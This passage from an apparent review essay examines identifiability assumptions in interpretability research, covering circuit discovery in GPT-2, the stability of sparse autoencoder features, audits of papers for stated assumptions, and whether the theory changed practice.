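For example, Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 for indirect object identification by replacing activations. Lin and Liu would want the paper to state its assumptions that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that the replacements do not activate dormant pathways, and that the difference between two logits captures the behaviour. Makelov and colleagues later challenged this kind of assumption about dormant pathways. If the paper had stated the assumption, readers would have known to look for the problem.

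SAEs need other assumptions, including that a feature cannot be split into simpler ones and that the dictionary matches the model's own units. Leask and colleagues have since cast doubt on both. They found that about a third of the features in a large SAE were missing from a smaller one, and that many features of large SAEs could be broken down into combinations of others.

Lin and Liu support their case with an audit of ten papers, none of which had a dedicated section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions, and four stated none. Half treated a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without explaining why the score identified the cause. They chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the results do not describe the whole field.

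A larger audit of 30 papers also reported no sections dedicated to assumptions, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the two coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details. Such a section would normally be in the main text. The coders' agreement on whether papers disclosed assumptions was also low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

Neither position paper measures whether practice has changed. The ten papers in the smaller audit date from 2023 and 2024, before most of the tests of SAE identifiability. They provide a baseline for anyone who repeats the full-text audit on papers from 2026.

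Some researchers will object that interpretability is engineering and needs no theory of causation. Lin and Liu answer that engineering papers can avoid the rule by making only descriptive claims. A more serious worry is that authors will copy a standard list of assumptions without thinking about them. Requiring authors to name a finding that would count against each assumption offers some protection, if reviewers enforce it.

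### Did the theory matter?

The strongest argument for this work's importance is that it gave researchers precise questions to ask about results they had previously taken at face value. Before 2025, a researcher could present a list of interpretable SAE features without training a second SAE to see whether the same features appeared. By the end of 2026, several studies had measured feature stability across random seeds, some had designed SAEs to improve it, and a major review had recommended reporting it. Causal abstraction also provided the scoring rule for a public benchmark. The position papers include a broader recommendation that researchers account for identifiability when they word ordinary empirical claims. Large SAE collections do not yet include identifiable SAEs, perhaps partly because methods often appear in published research before they become software defaults.

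One can argue that this work mattered little, because the decisions that affected the most research were made for other reasons. Google DeepMind gave SAEs a lower priority because probes did better on a practical task, and Anthropic adopted transcoders to study computation. Paulo and Belrose found by experiment that SAE features were unstable, and could have done so without any uniqueness theorem. Much of the adoption also came from people who had helped to develop the theory. Geiger had a role in the benchmark, and Joshi, Klindt and Reizinger, who had all published identifiability results, co-wrote the paper on causal claims.

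The first case is stronger for academic research on SAEs and causal abstraction, and the second for laboratories and standard tools. One reason for the difference is that the best theorems about language models concern the last layer, while practitioners mostly work on the middle layers. Another is that other theorems require conditions that nobody can check on a real model, such as which combinations of true features occur in its training data. The identifiable SAE is a partial exception, because its condition on the dictionary is easy to measure after training.

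Compute is another obstacle. Comparing five seeds means training five SAEs, which takes little compute for Pythia-160M but a lot for a set of cross-layer transcoders. Simple alternatives are also quick. A team that wants to detect harmful prompts can train a linear probe and test it on new prompts in an afternoon. The team would learn from an identifiability theorem only whether the probe's direction is unique under assumptions it cannot verify.
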